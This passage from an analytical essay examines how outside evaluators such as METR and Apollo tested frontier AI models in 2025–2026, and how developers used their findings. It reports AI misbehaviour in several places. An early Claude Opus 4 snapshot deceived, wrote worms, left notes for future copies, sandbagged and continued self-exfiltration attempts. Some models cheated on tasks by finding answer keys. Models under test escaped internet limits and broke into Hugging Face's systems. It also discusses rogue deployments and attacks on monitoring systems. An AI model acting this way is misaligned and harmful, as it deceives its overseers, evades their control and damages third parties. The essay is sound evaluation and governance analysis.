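| How cheating counts | GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon (95% interval) | Example: 16-hour tasks completed | Example: b | Example: horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 2 of 5 | 0.651 | About 10 hours |
| Runs left out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 2 of 3 | 0.376 | About 57 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | 4 of 5 | 0.203 | About 1,800 hours |

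In the example, two of the five attempts change the horizon by a factor of more than 170. Once a model succeeds on over half of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% beyond them, at a point determined only by its slope. If the curve is nearly flat, that point is very far out. METR's own set had no task longer than 30 hours, so a horizon of 71 or 270 hours is an extrapolation. Excluding the cheating runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

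Counting cheating as failure makes a poor upper limit, because a model that cheats on a task may also be able to do it honestly. METR noted that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, so a later user might get honest work from the same model just by changing the instructions. METR's 2024 guidelines did not allow evaluators to accept a failure that easy to fix. Counting cheating as success can overstate ability, since a model that finds the answer key hasn't shown that it can do the work. Overstating is the safer error for an upper limit, but a developer can't do much with a figure of "over 270 hours" from a test that METR trusts only up to 16 hours.

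METR relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It concluded from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. It did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research or met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's policy. As in 2025, OpenAI had the right to approve the text before publication.

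### The first Frontier Risk Report

METR had already tried an assessment that depended less on any single test. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and how hard one would be to stop. The procedure had four steps.

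1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. It also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its confidential information METR could disclose. It could remove details or have METR make them anonymous.
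4. METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments.

A company could withdraw at any time before it approved the disclosures in step 3, and METR would not have told the public. This is the procedure's most serious weakness, because a company that received an alarming private report could have withdrawn, and readers would have seen a less alarming report on the others. METR acknowledged that it designed the option to preserve its relationships with the companies. For the same reason, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions.

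METR could publish without approval, which was an improvement on its agreements with OpenAI. The timing was also better, because METR assessed the companies over a fixed period and did not have to wait for a release.

To judge what the agents could do, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. It combined the results with information about how the companies used agents. The agents were much worse at tasks that needed strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an opponent than at coding.

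METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR also considered whether the companies' monitoring would catch such attempts. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months.

METR says it had broad enough evidence to state this limit without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. The limit depended on particular weaknesses, such as poor stealth, so a model that improved only at coding would not have overturned it. But it described the agents of February and March, and METR's assessments of later models were much narrower.

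### Ten business days in September

METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, primarily on information from Anthropic and used its own tests only as supporting evidence. Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire about the model's capabilities and the controls on it, and an interview with a member of its AI R&D Intel team. METR also drew on what it had learned about earlier models for the Frontier Risk Report.

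Anthropic gave METR access to Mythos 5.1 and its visible reasoning for ten business days, half the time the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. METR tested it on three tasks. In Sunlight, an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report. Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a restricted version of a popular competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Language Model Conceptual Argumentation tests reasoning about abstract arguments that people have rated. Mythos 5.1 generally outperformed public models on these tasks.

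Three weeks later, METR (2026) published a similar summary for Claude Opus 5.5, again after ten business days of access. METR used five tasks, including the speedrun and the conceptual arguments. It asked whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR said it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 nonetheless cites external testing as consistent with its finding that the model was far from replacing the company's researchers. Both statements may be accurate, but someone who read only the system card could easily give METR's tests more weight than METR did.

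METR's reliance on Anthropic's scores had some advantages. A company would find it hard to manipulate 212 results in a consistent way, and outsiders can repeat the public benchmarks after the model's release. But the scores probably share some errors. If Anthropic elicited the model poorly, many scores would be too low.

Anthropic still had a test that could set an upper limit. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes CoBench, which gives a model the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood at a past date. The model has to find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less.

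Outsiders can't easily run such a test, because it consists of a company's confidential records. The test may also have understated Mythos 5.1's ability. The model scored slightly below Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the model tended to run shorter investigations for the same token budget, but didn't think this affected its score much.

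METR had even less evidence of its own when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2. On 23 September, METR (2026) judged that the model was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1, the more restricted version of Mythos 5.1, at tasks with checkable results. It based this judgement mainly on the speedrun and on Anthropic's questionnaire and interview. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. When it published the summary in November, it referred readers to a newer assessment for which it had seen much more inside Anthropic.

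METR did all three evaluations without payment. It drafted the summaries, Anthropic could review and edit them, and METR approved the final text.

### Longer tasks in November

On 20 November, METR introduced harder tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. Growth on checkable tasks was still exponential. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time was roughly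 3.6 months.

Models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told reporters that he welcomed the more creative tests and that the failures did not surprise him.

The failed designs are the same kind of evidence METR had for GPT-5. If METR elicited the models well, a success rate of zero is an upper limit on their ability to do one part of AI research. But researchers have to read every proposal and decide whether it is useful, which is hard to do for each new model in ten business days. Because no program can score such work, developers will find it harder to train models on it, so the limit may last longer than one from a coding test.

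The one-week horizon is less certain than it looks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's horizons to allow for errors in the human completion times. Taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be biased if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

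### What "on trend" can and cannot support

METR's conclusions about Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both relied on an argument from the trend in AI progress, and Anthropic used a similar one for Mythos 5.1. The argument is that progress has been fairly regular and the new model seems to lie near the trend line. Earlier models on the line could not cause the feared harm, so a model slightly further along it probably can't either.

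A trend in test scores can be good evidence against a sudden leap if the new model has not exhausted the tests. Anthropic combines its benchmarks into a version of Epoch AI's general capabilities index, on which Mythos 5.1 scores 162.0 (95% interval 158.2 to 169.0), compared with 160.7 for Opus 5 and 159.5 for Mythos 5. The top of that interval is less than ten points above Mythos 5. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent pace at 29 points a year, so ten points would take about four months. Anyone who accepts the scores can therefore be fairly confident that Mythos 5.1 was not a year ahead of Mythos 5.

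The same evidence is much less informative about the distance to a threshold, because an exponential trend eventually reaches any fixed level. If the best models have a 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, they will take a little over seven months to reach the one-month (167-hour) horizon that worried Kwa and colleagues. A model released in the summer of 2027 could already be at that level while staying exactly on trend.

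The argument becomes circular when the tests can't distinguish a model on the trend from one far above it. METR found Mythos 5's results consistent with the trend, but it could not set an upper limit for the model, so the same results may have been consistent with a much larger advance. The evaluator's conclusion then depends mostly on a prior belief in the trend. GPT-5.6 Sol poses a similar danger, because the trend was one of METR's reasons for doubting that the model was far ahead. If someone chose the 11.3-hour figure because it fitted the trend and then added it to the data, the data would seem to confirm the trend again. METR avoided this by refusing to treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

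An evaluator can also fit a new trend line after a jump. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 above its historical trend but on roughly the same trend as other models since Mythos Preview. It interpreted Mythos Preview as a single jump, after which progress continued at the old speed from a higher level. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had raised the possibility that the jump was the start of faster progress.

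Later evidence favoured that reading. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's work inside Anthropic indicated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.3 to 3 times). When dprkay drew other lines through METR's chart, a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted well. Whether a model is "on trend" therefore depends on which line the evaluator chooses, and an evaluator who chooses after seeing the model's results can nearly always find one that fits.

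*How to game the METR plot* makes a more radical objection, that the trend in time horizons follows almost automatically from the shape of METR's curve. If a new model completes one more task, its horizon is multiplied by some factor instead of rising by a fixed number of hours, which looks like continued exponential growth. The invented example supports part of this. Completing three of the five long tasks instead of two would raise the horizon from 10 hours to 30, more than six months of progress at METR's doubling time. But the curve doesn't determine how often models complete another task. The growth METR measures has changed speed, and it would stop if new models stopped doing better.

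The trend may also exaggerate what models can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from the general index with figures from OpenAI and Google for work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of this difference may arise because METR times newcomers to a project, who work far more slowly than insiders. If Naam is right, a limit taken from the trend is cautious for ordinary research, but less so for hacking, where a program can often check the result and real work is closer to the tests.

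### Forecasting uplift without a starting point

An evaluator allows for later uplift by adding it to a measured capability. If the measurement is only a lower bound, the sum is also a lower bound, so the evaluator can't say the total is below a threshold. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the uncertainty about the measured capability is larger than most plausible allowances for uplift. Half a level in METR's 2024 protocol doubles a horizon, but leaving out the cheating runs instead of counting them as failures multiplies Sol's by six.

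A trend across new models can't fill this gap, because someone who steals Mythos 5's weights does not get the results of Anthropic's next training run.

On METR's chart, dprkay noticed two unreleased models that shared dates with public ones and differed from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. If each pair started from the same pre-trained model, as dprkay supposes, the difference would be a rough measure of what other post-training could change. But this is a guess about two pairs, and Epoch AI's comparison of the early and released versions of Mythos Preview had suggested a gain of about four months in hacking.

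A model can also be on trend and still have a large elicitation gap. If evaluators give every model the same small token budget, they will underestimate all of them and still see a smooth trend. In AISI's hacking tests, a larger budget lengthened the best models' horizon sevenfold.

METR's open-ended tasks are a better starting point for measuring uplift from further post-training, because models still fail them. Evaluators could take a model that has never designed a useful evaluation and give another team three months to fine-tune it and improve its scaffold. The researchers who judged the model's earlier designs could then judge its new ones without knowing which version produced them.

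## What developers did with outside findings (2025 to mid-2026)

An outside finding can affect a developer's decision by several routes, and each would leave a different kind of record.

| Route | Record that would show the finding mattered |
|---|---|
| A paragraph in a system card | The developer says what it did because of the finding |
| Evidence for a threshold judgement | A threshold fixed before the test, an outside result on one side of it, and a decision that follows from the result |
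| A change to the model or its safeguards | The same evaluator's results before and after the change |
| A delay | A planned release date and a dated decision to postpone it, with the reason |
| A report to government | The government's response |

Publishing a paragraph about an outside finding is the easiest response for a developer. On its own, the paragraph proves only that the developer received the finding and was willing to publish it. Release delays are hard to confirm because outsiders rarely know when a company planned to release a model. Developers also find many problems themselves, and when a company and its evaluator both report the same fault, it is unclear which report prompted a later fix.

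### Apollo's advice on an early Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4, saved partway through training, for sabotage and deception. In the model's system card, Anthropic quotes Apollo's finding that this version engaged in more strategic deception than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It tried to write self-spreading worms, made up legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. It could also underperform on purpose when it learned that a high score would get it withdrawn.

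Apollo didn't think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming, but advised against deploying it "either internally or externally" because it deceived so often when deception was useful.

Anthropic replied that it had mostly seen the same behavior itself. It attributed this behavior largely to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message), a fault it had not yet corrected. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used an ordinary prompt. Details such as the company name "SocialMedia Co." also made it hard to judge how the model would behave in real use. Even so, Anthropic called the increase in this behavior over its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, highly concerning.

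Anthropic then released a later version of the model without test results from Apollo for that version. Based on similar scenarios it had run itself, Anthropic believed that the final model behaved roughly like other models already in use. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* calls it strange to pay for such a warning and not hire Apollo again for the final version, but describes companies that neither admit such risks nor try to reduce them as far worse.

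The objection is sound. Anthropic did change the model, but it had found the fault independently, so the change may have had nothing to do with Apollo's findings. Repeating Apollo's tests would at least have shown whether the fix worked in the scenarios that caused the alarm. There was some reason to doubt that it did, because Anthropic reports that another fault survived. If the final model was led to believe it had already begun copying itself off the company's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic had added training against this only very late. It didn't consider the behaviour an immediate threat, because the model rarely started such attempts and the company trusted its security to stop them.

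Anthropic's policy had no rule for how to respond to advice like Apollo's. Its thresholds concerned what a model can do, while Apollo's warning was mainly about what the snapshot tended to do. The finding about sandbagging was relevant to the thresholds, and Anthropic read samples of transcripts from its own tests for signs of it. It found some in one biological test. In about 2% of the transcripts, a version of the model trained not to refuse planned to give less detailed answers to avoid harm.

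### Safeguards for Claude Opus 4

The outside evidence on biological weapons was more clearly connected to a decision. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards, which it had never used before, and kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at level 2. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, which was the ability to give significant help with weapons to people with basic technical training, but it had not determined that the model had done so.

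Outside organisations contributed to much of the evidence. In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, and its biosecurity staff also spent three days questioning the models. Deloitte, SecureBio and the research company Signature Science helped develop two long virology tasks.

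| Evidence | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: score with Claude, divided by score without | 2.53 | 1.70 | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 |
| Virology task 1 | 83% | 55% | Rules out level 3 below 50%; rules it in above 80% |
| Virology task 2 | 72% | 64% | The same |
| Deloitte's questioning | Substantially more risk in parts of the process | Some improvement, too little to increase harm | None fixed beforehand |

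In the planning trial, Opus 4 was on the acceptable side of Anthropic's threshold, but Anthropic decided that the result was too close to it. That was sensible, because the trial was small. The group without Claude scored 25% ± 13% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. Taking the extremes of both ranges, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. The trial was also badly suited to finding a fivefold increase, since five times 25% is more than the maximum score.

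The decision on Sonnet 4 still depended largely on judgement. Both of the model's virology scores were in the middle zone where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation. Anthropic concluded from the evidence as a whole that the model didn't need level 3.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, using a report from one internal team and a critique of it by another. The system card does not state whether they would have decided differently without Deloitte's or SecureBio's work. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the safeguards that it had expected since Sonnet 3.7 that it might need them soon, and had decided to adopt them before it was sure that it needed them. The outside evidence supported the decision, but Anthropic might well have made the same one without it.

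Under the decision, Anthropic added classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with weapons. It also introduced more than 100 security measures, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. It reserved the right to remove or adjust these protections if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Shortly before the release, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic had narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. In its policy's list of changes, it explained that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from the few employees able to steal a model.

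A developer that adopts safeguards early does not need to forecast later uplift precisely. If Opus 4 was slightly below the threshold in May and better prompting pushed it above the threshold in August, the stronger safeguards would already be in place. A wrong forecast does the most damage when a developer relies on it to leave safeguards off.

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the American and British government institutes tested several versions of the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and their findings helped the company strengthen its safeguards. Testing successive versions lets an evaluator check whether a fix worked, which Apollo did not get the chance to do.

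The two institutes also tested Opus 4's dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic promised them a minimally redacted copy of its capability report. The system card describes what they tested but gives no results. Their work on chemical weapons mattered more than usual because Anthropic ran no specific chemical tests of its own and relied partly on their analysis. For nuclear risks, Anthropic relied on a US government agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which gives the company only high-level figures and guidance. Outside tests may therefore have had the most influence on chemical and nuclear risks, where the least information about them is public.

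### OpenAI's High threshold in biology

OpenAI made a similar decision in 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, as "High" capability in biology, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). A model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, that enables them to create known biological threats. The paper describes OpenAI's earlier model o3 as below High.

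OpenAI could put safeguards around ChatGPT Agent, but it was preparing to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which would have been much harder to justify if the model had been rated High.

### How OpenAI estimated the worst case for gpt-oss

Before releasing the model in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Its researchers removed the refusals and used the company's best methods to train separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from the threshold and further training was unlikely to change that.

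OpenAI measured the model's capability and the uplift from later training together, since the retrained model's score already includes whatever the attacker's work would add. The result is only as reliable as the assumptions about the attacker. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled attacker with strong training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch.

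The attacker's budget was generous. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that training the model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed $2 an hour, the original training would have cost about $4 million, which is the same order of magnitude as the attacker's budget. Anthropic's 2023 policy had allowed for further training at 1% of the original cost.

In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. In hacking, it scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges. Neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks, even with hints. SecureBio also tested the biology version and found that its average score on automated tests was similar to o3's and 3 to 5 points higher than that of DeepSeek R1, then a leading Chinese open model. According to OpenAI, SecureBio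 rated it below o3 in reliability and depth in a wider assessment that included manual testing.

OpenAI then asked whether the release would add much to what attackers could already download. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so OpenAI ran those comparisons itself. It found that at least one open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. OpenAI hadn't retrained the Chinese models in the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

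### What the reviewers advised

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the experiment, and results from a trial on another model, and they had an hour to question the researchers. METR reports that advice was in scope only if it concerned better elicitation or additional tests, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

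OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent. METR made 17 of the 22, including 6 of the urgent ones.

| METR's urgent advice | What OpenAI did | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the ProtocolQA test gives reliable results | Corrected a version that overstated performance, and retested all the models | Implemented |
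| Train on material closer to that test | Added some | Implemented |
| Show how biology and hacking scores change with more computation | Published this for one test, by METR's count | Implemented |
| State what resources and skills the attacker has | Defined them in the paper | Implemented |
| Separate refusals from real failures | Published results for a version without refusals | Implemented |
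| Give clear criteria for rating a model High | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but published no criteria | Partly addressed |

OpenAI at least partly followed all six, so the three urgent recommendations it rejected must have come from the other reviewers. One was to let the model attempt every test several times and keep the best attempt. OpenAI had tried this for hacking and expected little from repeating all the tests this way. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it represents real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI thought it provided a signal that no other test did. The third was to compare how often open and closed models refuse, but OpenAI thought it would learn little from this.

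ProtocolQA mattered so much because OpenAI's reassurance about gpt-oss depended on the model being no better than o3, and the case for o3 being below High relied heavily on this test. It consists of 108 questions about laboratory procedures that contain a serious error, and the model has to explain how to fix the procedure. METR noted that o3 had already exceeded the expert baseline on OpenAI's three other biology tests, but not on ProtocolQA. OpenAI strengthened its case by writing a new set of troubleshooting questions, on which o3 also scored below experts.

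The lack of criteria is a serious problem because "expert level" can mean several things. On OpenAI's test of practical knowledge that rarely appears in print, every model beat 63%, the score that separates the top fifth of experts from the rest, but none beat 80%, the score that experts reached by consensus. A company that has not said which baseline counts can choose one after seeing the results.

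METR asked OpenAI about its criteria twice. OpenAI first answered that it decides through a holistic process that considers factors including test results, threat models and safeguards. The second time, it said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them, explain the reasons for them or say how it had registered them. In its model card, OpenAI had listed clarifying the criteria among the recommendations it implemented. It also said that it had added plots of the effect of more attempts for both biology and hacking, but METR found them for only one test. Without METR's separate account, readers would have had only OpenAI's description of its response.

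### What the release decision rested on

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release the model. They say their paper doesn't settle the final judgment of risk, which also depends on threat models and available safeguards.

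The reviewers improved the evidence. Correcting ProtocolQA and separating refusals from failures could both have changed the result, and the review is the best-documented case from 2025 of outside advice changing a developer's test. But none of the three reviewers was responsible for judging whether the evidence justified the release. Someone could accept every fix to the method and still think that a model nearly as capable as o3 was too dangerous to release, or that OpenAI had set the High threshold in the wrong place.

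The experiment shows what a well-funded team could do with OpenAI's methods of mid-2025. This limits its use as an estimate of later uplift, because the weights will still be available when methods improve. Redwood Research's doubt about testing models with public weights applies here too. METR also pointed out a route missing from OpenAI's threat model. A biology company could retrain the model heavily for ordinary purposes and publish the result, and an attacker could then build on that version without paying for the retraining.

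Still, OpenAI's claim is unusually easy to check, because anyone with the skill and money can download gpt-oss-120b, train it further to try to beat o3's scores, and report the results. Only Anthropic could test its three-month forecast for Claude 3 Opus this way.

### The EU's code and California's law

Most of these tests were voluntary. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turned some of these practices into commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give their safety policies to the European Commission's AI Office.

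The code asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A signatory is exempt if it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The code also asks for state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what realistic attackers could achieve and guards against models that underperform on purpose.

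Evaluators must also get "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues note that the code allows three standards for this (best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes) without specifying when each applies. They propose matching the standards to their own access levels, but the code does not include this.

California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies, which must cover internal use of models, and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own policy. It is unclear what counts as a violation. It would be harder to show that a company had broken its promises about outside testing if those promises were vague.

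### Early access for the US government

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, argues that a licensing system has emerged in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

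This withdrawal and this restricted release have known dates or a known cause, but outsiders can't easily connect either one to a particular test. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A developer that shares a model early under these terms may learn that the government objects without the public learning why.

### Outside review in Anthropic's 2026 policy

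Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The old policy had committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now argued that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace. It separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months and said it aimed to have outsiders review them. It had tried outside review in 2025, when METR reviewed its pilot report on sabotage risk.

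The July 2026 version requires an outside review only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and has a public version that omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions themselves. Anthropic's leaders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can find that the public version omits too much. Since April, the trust has also been able to demand a review at any time and has had to approve the reviewers.

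Anthropic has set a high threshold and revised it more than once. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has probably doubled the pace of AI progress and seems likely to increase it further. In July, Anthropic specified that the second test is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep the overall pace of progress constant. AI could therefore be doing much of Anthropic's research without triggering the compulsory review.

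The terms for reviewers are better than those METR had with OpenAI in 2025. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation's income must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They receive the report with almost nothing removed. They must keep confidential information secret but can publish anything else, including criticism of the redactions and of Anthropic's conduct during the review. However, Anthropic may give different sections to different reviewers, so possibly no outsider will see the whole argument.

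The timing is the weakest part of the process. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and any plans that depend on it, then send it to the board and the trust. Outside reviewers get the report within a week of that, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. The comments could therefore arrive more than five weeks after the decision, about models that may already have been in use for months, so reviewers can influence the next decision more easily than the one under review. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust see the report.

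If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. OpenAI had made a similar argument when it compared gpt-oss with other open models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that this reasoning could lower standards across the industry, because each company can cite the others' models as justification. Outside reviewers would be well placed to test such an argument, but Anthropic's policy doesn't require their review in this case.

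### Who chooses the evaluator, the scope and the response

The same assessment scored the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Under many of the policies, a company only "may consider" steps such as pausing development, and it is unclear who can veto a decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover written commitments, which can differ from what a company does. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards than its trial result strictly required.

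A company that chooses its evaluator might be expected to choose a friendly one. The published record gives only limited support to this worry. Anthropic hired Apollo, received advice not to deploy, and printed it in its own system card. No law required the test, and Charnock and colleagues note that companies often undertake outside assessments voluntarily. A ban on voluntary arrangements would have left the public knowing less about Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss. (Unwelcome findings that a company suppressed would, of course, be missing from the record.)

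The criticism is stronger on scope. OpenAI excluded from the gpt-oss review any advice on whether to release the weights or on work that would take more than 14 business days. Time limits are reasonable for a company with a product to ship, but people could easily take the reviewers' participation as approval of the release, which nobody had asked them to give.

How developers choose to respond to outside findings matters most. Anthropic decided on its own that it had dealt with Apollo's concerns, and OpenAI decided on its own that its unpublished thresholds were good enough. Both companies could have answered the criticism with little effort. Anthropic could have let Apollo repeat its tests on the final model, even after release, and OpenAI could have shown METR its biology thresholds in confidence before the experiments began.

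Evaluators can't easily insist on such terms while access is voluntary, because a developer that dislikes the terms can invite someone else or nobody. METR accepted that companies could quietly leave its Frontier Risk Report for much the same reason. A legal duty to use outside evaluators strengthens the evaluators' position, because developers can no longer refuse them all. But the EU's code still lets the developer appoint the evaluator, and it gives an evaluator who advises against deployment no power to stop the release.

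## Evaluators working inside the companies (September to December 2026)

In mid-2026, OpenAI models under internal testing bypassed the limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses the break-in to explain why the usual outside tests are too narrow. An evaluator with API access can test how well a model hacks. But the model's chance to hack anything depends on how the developer monitors its own agents and what it lets them access, which nobody can test through an API.

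API tests had also become less informative about what models could do. In June, METR had run its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5 and found no upper limit to the model's abilities. Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model won't be enough to detect scheming either, because by the end of training a model may have learned to recognise tests. The training records might show when the model began to deceive habitually and what rewarded the deception.

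In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access close to that of its staff. METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when one employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In October, METR published the results of another three-week exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's monitoring system. Both attacks on monitoring found new vulnerabilities, so even one or two people working inside a company can find faults that its staff have missed.

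### The promises and Anthropic's terms

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. He proposed that every frontier company give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would do so whatever the others did (passage quoted in full in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

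On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. So it wants outsiders to see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. It also said that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess.

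EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports further terms. The table compares them with the terms Apollo accepted from OpenAI a month later.

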